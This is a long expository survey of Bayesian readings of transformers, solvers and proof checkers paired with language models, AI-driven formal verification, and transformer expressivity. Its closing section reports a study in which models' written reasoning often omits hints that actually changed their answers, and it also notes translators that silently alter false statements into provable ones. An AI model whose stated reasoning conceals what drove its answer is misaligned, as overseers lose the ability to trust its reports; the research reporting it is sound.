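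The order effects come from positional encoding, which marks each token's position in the sequence. When Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers on coin tosses without positional encoding, the order of the tosses made no difference to the output beyond rounding error. All four standard kinds of positional encoding they tried made the output depend somewhat on order. A language model has to be sensitive to order, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words but mean different things.

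"Bayesian in expectation" is a stronger claim than the theorem proves, because the split holds for any predictor, good or bad. The evidence that the averaged predictions are close to Bayesian comes from two fairly small models on simple statistical tasks. A user also normally gets a prediction from one order, not the average. But on 1,200 questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, averaging over 16 orders of the worked examples in the prompt only changed accuracy from 69.9% to 70.1%, which is within the margin of error.

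### Transformers trained where the Bayesian answer is known

A proof that first appeared in October 2025 concerns networks trained on tasks drawn from a prior. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, Wakayama and Suzuki (2026) start from a standard fact about squared error:

average error = distance from the Bayesian prediction + posterior variance.

Suppose the examples in a prompt leave two equally likely values for the answer, 2 and 6. The Bayesian prediction is their mean, 4, and the posterior variance is also 4. A prediction of 5 has an average squared error of (9 + 1)/2 = 5, which is the squared distance from the mean, 1, plus the variance, 4. Training can reduce only the squared distance, because reducing the variance requires more examples in the prompt.

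Wakayama and Suzuki prove an upper limit on the first part that shrinks towards zero as the network grows and sees more training prompts. They assume that each prompt contains numerical inputs and outputs, where each output is a bounded function of the input plus noise, and that the training and test prompts come from the same mixture of task types. They also assume that a small change in the examples changes the Bayesian prediction only slightly, and that training finds the best possible weights. The network is a special transformer that gives every example equal attention, so the order of the examples can't affect its predictions and the objection from the martingale test doesn't arise.

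The paper also proves that an ideal Bayesian learner quickly identifies the type of task it faces, because the probability it assigns to the wrong types falls exponentially with the number of examples. In the experiments, an ordinary transformer with the GPT-2 design behaved much like this ideal learner. Neither the proof nor the experiments involve natural text, so "provably" in the title applies to in-context learning in this setting, not in chat models.

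In *Learning Source Structure* (October 2026), Feder and Urbanke ask whether Bayes' theorem can predict how a trained transformer behaves, including its mistakes. In one of their set-ups, each of 64 symbols stands for a square on an 8 × 8 board. The row of the next square depends only on the current row, and the column only on the current column. Every sequence uses new random rules. A predictor that treats rows and columns separately has to learn two tables of 64 probabilities each, instead of one table of 4,096.

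They trained small transformers on such sequences and compared them with a Bayesian predictor that was given the kind of source and the prior, but not the rules of the particular sequence. They then tested both in unfamiliar situations, including one where they secretly shuffled the labels of the squares so that rows and columns were no longer independent. A flexible learner would eventually adapt, but the Bayesian predictor never does because its prior rules out any other structure. The transformer failed by almost the same amount.

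| Test | Bayesian prediction (bits) | Transformer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Saved over 256 coin tosses by learning that the coin is either 20% or 80% heads | 2.290 | 2.293 |
| Lost per symbol after the labels are shuffled | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| Lost per symbol after the rules for both rows and columns change | 0.345 | 0.350 |
| Gained per symbol by using what followed the same symbol earlier | 0.262 | 0.263 |

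The third row is the weakest evidence. Its Bayesian figure is twice the loss from changing only one set of rules, and Feder and Urbanke note that any predictor that treats rows and columns separately and equally would show this doubling. The result with shuffled labels is more convincing, because there is no reason to expect a network that had learned some generally good method of prediction to fail in the same way as the Bayesian predictor.

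Structure that isn't visible in the symbols was harder to learn. When the assignment of labels to squares changed with every sequence, two-layer transformers did slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignored rows and columns, losing 0.143 and 0.134 bits per symbol in two runs, compared with the predictor's 0.124. Eight-layer transformers with more training lost 0.040, close to the 0.038 lost by the fully informed Bayesian predictor.

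The largest of these networks had 26 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. Feder and Urbanke expect the match to fail when the training data are not fresh draws from a stable family of sources, because there is then no definite Bayesian predictor to imitate. Internet text may well not meet this condition. They also write that agreement in loss "does not establish posterior computation".

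### Is every transformer a Bayesian network?

*Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (Coppola, 2026) makes a bolder claim, that the computation inside a transformer already is probabilistic inference. The claim is about sigmoid transformers, whose layers use the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), while most language models use other functions. According to the paper's theorem, for any weights W there is a graph G(W) on which one pass through a layer is one round of weighted belief propagation, a version of Pearl's message-passing method.

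Coppola builds the graph from the network. Each token position becomes a node, and a number from the network's internal state at that position becomes the node's belief. The edges come from attention, the mechanism by which a transformer gathers information from other positions. The rest of the layer combines two incoming beliefs, m₀ and m₁, into

σ(w₀ logit(m₀) + w₁ logit(m₁) + b), where logit(m) = log(m/(1 − m)).

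If w₀ = w₁ = 1 and b = 0, this is the correct way to combine two independent pieces of evidence, starting from even odds. Beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4 correspond to odds of 4 and 2/3, which multiply to 8/3, or a probability of 73%. But the theorem allows any weights, and under its definition the result is still weighted belief propagation. If w₀ is 3, the layer counts the first piece of evidence three times, and the result is 98%. MYCIN's formula made much the same mistake with the three news reports about Chernobyl.

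Coppola calls the proof "definitional" because the graph is constructed to make the two computations match. Coppola answers the objection that this makes the theorem trivial by saying that nobody designed the transformer as belief propagation, so it is informative that the two have the same form. That is a fair point about the formulas, but the theorem can't explain why trained networks predict well, because it holds equally for a network with random weights that outputs nonsense.

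The graph also lacks most of what makes a Bayesian network useful. Attention depends on the prompt, so the graph changes with each prompt. It will usually contain loops, where belief propagation may not settle or may settle on the wrong probabilities. Its nodes are positions in a text rather than claims such as "there is a burglary", so nobody could dispute an arrow as a doctor could with PATHFINDER. A proof checker has verified that the theorem follows from Coppola's definitions, but not that those definitions capture what people mean by a Bayesian network. On this evidence, the general theorem redescribes the model's arithmetic in Bayesian terms.

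Coppola's narrower results are more informative. Coppola proves that a transformer with enough layers can be given weights that carry out exact belief propagation on any graph without loops. Coppola also proves that a sigmoid transformer gives exact posteriors for every input on such a problem only if it has weights of that kind, a condition that a trained network could fail to meet. In a small test, Coppola trained a transformer with about 5,000 parameters on random graphs with two unknowns, and its posteriors were off by less than 0.001 on average. Its training targets were the correct posteriors, so the test doesn't show what a network learns from text.

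### Predicting well and holding coherent beliefs

In the two-coin example, the Bayesian prediction depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. It is 0.5 for a difference of 0, 0.68 for 1, and 0.765 for 2. A network could therefore predict perfectly without any belief about the coins, by tracking this difference and looking up the answer. Chlon and colleagues found signs of something similar in Qwen2.5. They copied part of the model's internal state from a run on one list of tosses into a run on a list with a different count. This moved the prediction up to 88% of the way to the prediction for the first list, while copying a random part had almost no effect.

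Such a network's beliefs are coherent only if its predictions agree with its answers to other questions. After two heads, a prediction of 0.765 implies a 94% chance that the coin is the one that lands heads 80% of the time. If the network predicts 0.765 but gives that coin a probability of 70% when asked, the two outputs are inconsistent, because 70% would imply a prediction of 0.62. A test that scores only next-toss predictions would not detect this inconsistency.

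A formula that closely fits a model's behaviour can also be only approximately Bayesian. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a formula with a prior and accumulating evidence to the answers of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Its predictions for cases left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. But the formula departs from Bayes' rule by giving each extra example less weight. If ten independent examples multiply the odds by 1,000, twenty equally strong ones should multiply them by a million under Bayes' rule, but in the fitted formula the increase is smaller.

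In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues looked for beliefs inside models that Linlu Qiu and colleagues had trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers, so it can gradually infer how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. One version of Google's Gemma 2 learned from the user's true choices, while another learned to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant, which often guesses wrong in early rounds because it doesn't yet know the user's preferences.

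The imitator agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices and about a third, the chance level, for the original model. This measure naturally favours the imitator, so its mistakes are more informative, and they were sensible. When it disagreed with the assistant, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%. The version trained on true choices gave them 48% and 26%.

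Tsvilodub and colleagues set out four requirements, each harder to meet than the last. A model must act like a Bayesian, represent the right beliefs internally, use those beliefs when it chooses, and turn them into choices as the theory prescribes. Both trained models met the first two to some degree, and a simple formula could estimate the Bayesian assistant's beliefs from activity in their middle layers. Only the imitator showed evidence of meeting the third, and that evidence was partial. Altering its internal beliefs changed its recommendations somewhat, but no single layer or token accounted for the whole effect. The version trained on true choices represented more information about the user than its recommendations reflected. When the researchers gave it the imitator's beliefs, its recommendations improved but remained worse than the imitator's.

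Frank Ramsey's Dutch book argument from 1926 can be used to test whether a model's probabilities are coherent without looking inside the model. The argument treats the probability someone gives an event as the price they would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the event happens. Someone who gives a team a 60% chance of winning and a 50% chance of not winning would pay $1.10 for two bets that together return $1. A guaranteed loss like this is possible exactly when the probabilities break a basic law of probability.

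In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) used this test on language models in October 2026, with forecasting questions about politics, technology and entertainment. They asked related questions both within one chat and in separate chats. Separate chats are harder because the model has no access to its earlier answers. They also tested updating in ProteinWorld, a made-up science where the model runs experiments to work out which class a protein belongs to. Each game has new classes and measurements, so the model can't recall the answer from its training. A formula gives the correct posterior in the easy version, but computing it in the hard version requires simulation.

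Without written reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule when they updated their beliefs. Models that reasoned before answering computed the posteriors in the easy version exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. Those that could also run code closely approximated the posteriors in the hard version. A model that can run code doesn't have to do the inference inside the network. It can write a program that specifies the hypotheses and likelihoods and then applies Bayes' theorem. This is close to how probabilistic programming languages were meant to be used, except that a network does the modelling instead of a person.

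## Logic returns to check what neural networks propose, 2022 to 2026

A language model that can run code can also write logical formulas and pass them to a program that applies strict rules of inference. Usually, a neural network proposes something, such as a proof or a translation of a problem into formulas, and a logical program accepts or rejects it. Bobrow and Stefik argued in 1987 that deduction can check the steps of an argument but can't suggest which steps to try, and researchers now use neural networks to suggest them.

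Pairing a neural network with a logical checker works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but anyone can check them by multiplying 89 by 97. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that when language models write proofs, "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. A network that finds a valid proof once in a thousand attempts is very unreliable on its own, but with a checker it becomes a usable source of proofs, as long as each attempt takes little compute.

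Logicians welcomed this change. Avigad (2025), in *Is Mathematics Obsolete?*, recalls that the rise of neural networks felt like "an existential threat" to people who had spent their careers on symbolic methods. Avigad works at Carnegie Mellon, where Simon and Newell taught, and could not find the word "logic" on the university's web pages about AI.

### Solvers, provers and proof checkers

Only part of what came back is first-order logic.

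| Program | Logic | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solver | Propositional | Finds truth values that make every clause true, or reports that there are none |
| First-order prover, such as Prover9 | First-order | Searches for a proof that a conclusion follows |
| SMT solver, such as Z3 | First-order, with arithmetic built in | Looks for values that satisfy all the formulas |
| Proof checker, such as Lean or Rocq | Type theory | Checks every step of a finished proof |

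SAT (satisfiability) solvers were heavily used long before language models. In 2016 Marijn Heule and two colleagues used one to test whether you can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no solution of a² + b² = c² is all one colour. Each number n gets a basic sentence, "n is red". The solution 3, 4, 5 becomes two clauses, one requiring that at least one of the three is red and the other that at least one isn't. The solver found a colouring for the numbers up to 7,824 and proved that none exists up to 7,825.

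SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers accept quantifiers and have built-in rules for arithmetic, so a user can write "x > 16" without first defining numbers. Church and Turing's result still applies to them, and on harder problems they sometimes return "unknown" or run out of time.

Lean comes from a different tradition. In its type theory, a statement is a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof is an object of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair of a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes such a pair and swaps its parts. If a language model wrote a function that returned the pair unswapped, Lean would find a proof of A where the type requires a proof of B, and would reject it. A small program called the kernel does this checking. The rest of the software, which helps people and networks write proofs, can be large and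 contain many mistakes without letting a bad proof through.

Type theory also lets users make statements about all properties or all functions, which mathematicians do routinely and first-order logic doesn't allow directly. Mathematicians could write nearly all the same mathematics in first-order set theory, but far more awkwardly. McCarthy wanted a database of facts that any program could use for any purpose. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, is perhaps the closest anyone has come, though it covers only mathematics.

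### From English to a verdict

Suppose a library's notice reads "Only people over 16 may borrow films." Ben is 15, and Ann is three years older than Ben. May either of them borrow films? A language model could translate the problem for an SMT solver as

∀x (Borrow(x) ⇒ age(x) > 16)

age(Ben) = 15

age(Ann) = age(Ben) + 3

To find out whether Ben may borrow films, the program adds the formula Borrow(Ben) and uses the solver to check whether all the formulas can be true together. For Ben, the library's rule becomes the clause ¬Borrow(Ben) ∨ age(Ben) > 16. The solver first ignores the arithmetic and treats "age(Ben) > 16" as a statement that is either true or false. Since Borrow(Ben) is true, the clause forces "age(Ben) > 16" to be true as well. The arithmetic part of the solver then finds that this conflicts with age(Ben) = 15 and adds a clause forbidding the combination. No truth values are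 left to try, so the solver reports that the formulas are unsatisfiable, which means Ben may not borrow films.

For Ann, who is 18, the solver finds one possible world where she may borrow films and another where she may not, so the answer is "uncertain". The notice excludes people aged 16 and under, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone older may borrow films, since the library might also require a membership card.

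Now suppose the language model gets the arrow the wrong way round and writes ∀x (age(x) > 16 ⇒ Borrow(x)).

| Question | Correct translation | Arrow reversed |
|---|---|---|
| May Ben borrow films? | No | Uncertain |
| May Ann borrow films? | Uncertain | Yes |

Both answers are now wrong. The solver's proof that Ann may borrow films is valid, but it relies on a rule that differs from the library's. Even deciding which translation is correct takes some judgement, because many people reading such a notice would assume that Ann may borrow films.

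Systems built for translation make subtler errors. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from the benchmark FaithformBench. A translator called Kimina received the deliberately false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51". The right answer is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. Kimina's Lean version made x a natural number, but 3 raised to a natural number is never 5. The premise is therefore impossible, and anything follows from it, as from the contradictory sentences about Opus the penguin. Lean would accept a proof of the false claim.

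FaithformBench found such silent changes in every specially trained translator it tested, and they were worst in the translators best at handling correct statements. A translator that has learned to produce provable statements may tend to repair a false one. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent that translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean could process 89.5% of the agent's statements, but only 60.5% had the right meaning. So nearly a third of the statements Lean could process were wrong translations.

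Another option is to let the language model resolve ambiguities and leave the translation to fixed rules. Coppola (2026), in *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval*, argues that formal approaches to language failed because people had to write every rule and dictionary entry by hand, and that language models can now do that work. In Coppola's tests, a grammar translated all 33 sentences correctly once their ambiguities were resolved. So small a sample shows little about how the method would handle newspaper text, but the argument deserves a larger test because Cyc's staff spent decades writing this kind of material by hand.

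### Does a solver still help?

In 2023, adding a solver usually improved a language model's accuracy on logic problems. Liangming Pan and colleagues published Logic-LM, in which a language model translates a problem into symbolic form, a solver answers it, and the model revises its translation if the solver returns an error message. They tested it on FOLIO, a set of about 1,400 conclusions, written in English by people, that are each true, false or uncertain given a few premises. GPT-4 got 71% right when it reasoned in writing and 79% with the solver. On PrOntoQA, which uses short chains of simple rules, it did worse with the solver, scoring 83% compared with 99% when it reasoned in writing.

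The same year, Theo Olausson and colleagues published LINC, which translates each problem into logic several times, runs Prover9 on each translation, and takes the most common answer. On ProofWriter, whose sentences come from templates such as "if something is green then it is rough", the prover raised GPT-4's score by 26 percentage points. With the prover, StarCoder+, a model with only 15.5 billion parameters, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4 did with written reasoning. On FOLIO, GPT-4 did about equally well with and without the prover.

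The two methods made different mistakes. Written reasoning sometimes contained invalid steps or missed a long chain of deductions. Translation tended to omit facts that the text left unstated. Given one premise about people who live in France and another that Ann lives in Paris, Prover9 can't connect them unless the translation includes the fact that Paris is in France, which a human reader already knows. Cyc's staff faced the same problem on a larger scale.

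Language models that reason at length before answering have since become much better at deduction, but solvers still help most when there are many combinations to search. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) found that GPT-4o did better without a solver when a problem needed only a few deductive steps, while a solver helped a lot with puzzles that require repeated guessing and backtracking. Given one worked example of how to write the constraints for a solver, even CodeLlama-13B, a small model from 2023, beat GPT-4o on hard "zebra" puzzles, where clues such as "the Norwegian lives next to the blue house" determine who lives where.

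Two other tests from 2025 fit this pattern. In ZebraLogic, by Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved 81% of 1,000 logic grid puzzles but fewer than half of the largest ones, which a solver can handle almost instantly. SATBench turned propositional formulas into stories and tested whether models could tell if all the conditions in a story could be true at once. On hard stories whose conditions conflicted, OpenAI's o4-mini was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing that conditions conflict requires ruling out every possible arrangement, while a single working arrangement is enough to show that they are compatible.

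The results on FOLIO itself are less clear. *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026) used its 203 validation problems with a corrected answer key. An agent that translated the problems for the solver Z3 scored 86.7%, against 73.9% for one that reasoned in writing. But the researchers had used a solver to check and repair the answers, which may have favoured the agent that relied on one. If the official translation of a sentence leaves out something any reader would assume, an agent that reasons from the English can be marked wrong for assuming it.

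The strongest models of late 2026 would score higher on all these tests, so the exact figures are out of date. The solver's advantage on large puzzles should last longer, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with puzzle size. Choosing between the two methods matters less now, since a model that can run code can reason in prose about an easy problem and write a solver program for a hard one.

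### Mathematics

In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Avigad describes AlphaProof as a learning algorithm running on top of Lean. During training, the network tried to prove or disprove about 80 million Lean statements, most of them machine translations of problems written in ordinary language, and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. Mistranslations did little harm in training because the network could still practice on the resulting statements. For the contest, people translated the problems into Lean by hand.

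A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary prose, without Lean. Networks don't need a proof checker to find proofs, at least at this level. Human graders could mark the answers, though, because an Olympiad answer is only a few pages long and a grader can read it in an afternoon.

Checking becomes more valuable as proofs get longer. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages, and experts took months to verify it. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced that Claude had produced the first complete computer-checked proof. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. The theorem was already known to be true and much of the strategy was in the literature, so Claude's job was to fill in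 every step that human authors leave to the reader.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

OpenAI also claims that its models have settled how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices must grow with n. The school method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and by 2024 other researchers had reduced the exponent to about 2.371. Many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how the models arrived, in two stages, at a proof that it is 9/4.

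In October they proved that methods exist with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4. Several mathematicians then gave their own proofs, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, wrote out the algorithm. On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can do better. If a faster method existed, it could be used to shrink a certain kind of network that tests whether all the items in a list are different. Repeating this would make the network smaller than another theorem allows, so no faster method can exist.

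The paper also shows that, for every n, multiplying two n × n grids takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 10,000, that is 500 million, five times the number of entries in the answer.

Lean checked the exponent but not this more detailed limit. Maier reports that the file containing the formal statement is short and readable. It defines a program as a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications, counts each as one step, and states that the best possible exponent is 9/4. The file leaves out division, which the paper allows, but Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't change the exponent in most number systems, including the real numbers. A mathematician can find out what Lean confirmed by reading this file, without reading the proof.

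On 5 December the auditing website Go Check Yourself rebuilt the 257,771-line proof from scratch, as reported in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026). Two separately written checkers, one in C++ and one in Rust, accepted the proof. They found no missing steps and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

The audit also filled a gap between the paper and the formal proof. The paper implies that an ordinary circuit of on-off switches needs more than a fixed number of switches per bit to detect repeated items in a long list. OpenAI's Lean proof covered only a special kind of network and left the step to ordinary circuits in prose. Go Check Yourself wrote that step in Lean, then proved that circuits which detect repeats exist under its formal definition. This second proof shows that "every such circuit is large" is not true merely because no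 such circuits exist, unlike Kimina's theorem, which was true only because no natural number satisfied its premise.

Errors in OpenAI's unchecked work show why formal checking is useful. In October the company withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts, none of them formalised, after someone found a sign error. Maier, writing about the matrix result, treats this record of errors as a reason to give the formalised parts more weight.

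### Software

The same tools can prove that a program does what its specification requires. Dafny is a programming language that passes a program and its specification to an SMT solver. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes the older division of labour, in which the programmer often has to add hints for the solver. For a loop that adds up a list, the hint might be "after k steps, the total is the sum of the first k numbers". The solver checks that this holds at the start and that each step preserves it, so the final total must be right. Few programmers know how to write these hints, so the project built a tool that uses a language model to write them. A wrong hint does no harm because the solver rejects it.

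Writing proofs by hand took a lot of work. The proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler. The seL4 operating system kernel has only about 8,700 lines of C, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) cites a figure of 20 person-years for verifying it. The same paper describes a project with a company called Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

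The team started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data to a library and watch for crashes. Random testing cannot cover every input, since even a 100-byte file has about 10²⁴⁰ possible contents. Claude instead proved a "for all" statement about each of 239 test programs, namely that it finishes normally, with no crash or memory error, on every input under 64 megabytes. The Rocq proof checker accepted the proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, so some of the proofs apply only to the repaired code.

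The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires, but most of Claude's proofs show only that a program doesn't crash. An image viewer that displayed a blank page for every file would pass. Claude's proofs also cover only the parts of each library that the test programs use, compiled for RISC-V, a chip design that few phones or laptops contain. They assume that Linux and the hardware behave as the team's model describes. OpenNET lists several further omissions, including programs that run several threads at once and libraries loaded while a program is running.

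Claude also proved some stronger properties, including that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, conforms to the published standard. It also proved that a new interpreter for part of Python follows a formal description of the language. No proof could show that this description matches the Python people actually use, which has no official mathematical definition, so the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the differences were known edge cases.

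At Google DeepMind, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) took on a more demanding specification in *AlphaProof Code*, verifying the main security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One of these is that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. The proofs apply to the unmodified machine code for the kind of processor found in most phones. People guided one agent in writing the specifications, and other agents then worked on the proofs without human help. They produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules describing the processor. Lean checks the proofs, but someone still has to make sure the specifications and rules are correct.

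This is now the hard part, according to Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services. In an example they give, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses a published method called Raft to keep copies of its data on several machines. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Such models from leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real program.

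Asking another language model to review the specification helps only partly. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI-written specifications accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones, and AI reviewers missed a quarter of these failures. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into logic with a fixed program wherever possible, because correcting an error in one of its rules fixes every translation that used the rule. Where that isn't possible, they suggest running the translation and the original program on the same random inputs, as the team did with Python.

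Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about these methods but finds little reassurance in the claim that a system has been formally verified, because people use the phrase for very different guarantees. "Claude verified this library" could mean that the library never crashes on one kind of chip, or that it does everything its users expect. The only way to tell is to read the formal statement, and so far a person still has to do that.

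## What the change means for trusting a machine's reasoning

Unlike a Lean proof, most answers from language models don't formally state what they have established. Van den Broeck describes symbolic reasoning, whether logical or probabilistic, as correct on all problems but limited in scope and intractable. He describes a transformer's reasoning as correct on many problems, unlimited in scope and tractable. The table separates logic from probability and adds two properties that matter to someone deciding whether to believe an answer.

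| | Logical prover | Bayesian network | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the premises guarantee the conclusion? | Yes | They fix its probability, if the calculation is exact | No |
| Are the steps shown the steps used? | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Does confidence match accuracy? | Only if the premises are true | Only if the graph and its numbers are right | Varies with training and question, often overconfident |
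| What can it answer? | Questions someone has put into its formal language | Questions about the variables in its graph | Almost anything people can put into words |

### What provers and Bayesian networks offer

Delgrande and colleagues call a procedure sound if it derives only true conclusions from true premises. Resolution is sound, and each line of a resolution proof comes from earlier lines that a reader can check. The program may have tried thousands of other steps that it didn't print, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. But a prover can't represent doubt about its premises. One prover concluded that Opus the penguin flies, and a solver given the library's rule backwards proved that Ann may borrow films.

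Anyone can repeat the arithmetic that produces a Bayesian network's answer from its graph and tables, though programs often have to approximate the answer for large networks. The probabilities are reliable only to the extent that the network's independence assumptions hold. A network that treated the three news reports about Chernobyl as independent would be as overconfident as MYCIN. In 1997 Domingos and Michael Pazzani showed that idiot Bayes can often choose the right category even when its probabilities are badly wrong, so a good record of diagnoses doesn't prove that a program's probabilities are accurate.

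Both methods are narrow. PATHFINDER, for example, could answer questions only about lymph nodes. A language model can discuss lymph nodes, library rules and Chernobyl in one conversation, but it may be wrong about any of them, as o4-mini often was about SATBench's hard logic stories.

### A transformer's single pass as a sentence of logic

A transformer produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) studied transformers that read a text and answer yes or no after one pass. They proved that every such network can be matched by a sentence of first-order logic, extended with "majority" quantifiers, that is true of exactly the texts the network accepts.

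The objects in this logic are positions in the text. The formula a(i) means that the token at position i is "a", and l < k means that position l comes before position k. Besides "for all" and "there exists", the logic has a quantifier M, which means "for at least half of the positions". Merrill and Sabharwal give the example of a sentence that accepts a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's:

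(Mi. a(i)) ∧ (Mj. b(j)) ∧ ¬∃k, l (a(k) ∧ b(l) ∧ l < k)

The first two parts require at least half of the tokens to be a's and at least half to be b's, so the text must have equal numbers of each. The last part forbids any b before an a. The text "aaaabbbb" passes, "aaabbbbb" fails because only three of its eight tokens are a's, and "baaaabbb" fails because it starts with a b.

According to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), ordinary first-order logic can describe simplified transformers whose attention picks out single positions, but not those whose attention averages over many positions, as real ones do. Averaging makes it possible to check whether at least half the tokens are a's, and ordinary first-order logic can't express "at least half" in this setting.

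The proof represents the transformer as a circuit of simple switches, each of which turns on when enough of its inputs are on. A circuit of fixed depth can carry out each operation in a transformer layer, and the network has a fixed number of layers, so the circuit for the whole network also has fixed depth. A 1990 result shows that circuits of this kind, if they follow a regular enough pattern, compute exactly what the sentences with majority quantifiers define. The proof assumes that the precision of the network's numbers grows slowly with the length of the text. This is realistic because one common 16-bit format is precise enough to spread attention evenly over about 100 million tokens.

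A circuit of fixed depth probably can't carry out arbitrarily long chains of steps in which each depends on the last. Examples include checking whether a set of propositional Horn clauses is consistent, where each deduction may make another possible, and whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets. These limits rest on unproved conjectures. Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (August 2026) that it was still open whether such circuits can do everything an ordinary computer can do in polynomial time. A few limits are certain. For example, no transformer of this kind can compute the permanent of every table of 0s and 1s (a quantity like the determinant, but without the minus signs).

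All these limits concern inputs of unlimited length, so a particular network might handle every chain of up to 20 deductions and fail only on longer ones. The theorem shows that every network has a matching sentence, but Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many sentences have no matching network.

Merrill and Sabharwal see their result as a challenge to any rigid division between neural and symbolic models. But the result doesn't make a language model's answers more reliable, because, like Coppola's theorem about Bayesian networks, it holds even for a network with random weights. They hoped that translating real networks into this logic might help people understand them, but left that to future research.

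### What written steps add

A model that writes intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, can read its own earlier tokens on each new pass. For the Horn clauses, it can write down one conclusion, use it to derive the next, and continue as long as necessary. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much this adds to what the model can compute for an input of n tokens. The second row also reflects later results that Kolaitis and Sengupta describe.

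| Written steps | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| None | At most what first-order logic with majority quantifiers can define |
| About log n | Nothing beyond the same class of fixed-depth circuits |
| About n | Simulating any machine with a fixed number of internal states |
| About n² | Finding whether a route exists through one-way streets |
| Any polynomial number | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, including Horn-clause consistency |

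These results show that suitable weights exist for a somewhat idealised transformer, but not that training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps may take too much computation to be practical.

In November 2026, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that adding reasoning steps keeps increasing the range of problems a model can solve. For example, some problems can be solved in about n^1.01 steps but not in any fixed multiple of n, and similar gaps exist at larger step counts. Unlike most of the limits on a single pass, this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. Much of this ability seems to come from the steps rather than the network. According to *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026), even one artificial neuron that reads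 its own output can compute anything that polynomial-size circuits can, given polynomially many steps and weights that may differ for each input length.

A network can also do the extra steps by passing information repeatedly through the same layers before it writes anything, which would leave a user no steps to read. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such loops can do any deterministic computation that the same number of written steps can do.

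### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

The usual test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint influenced it, and researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

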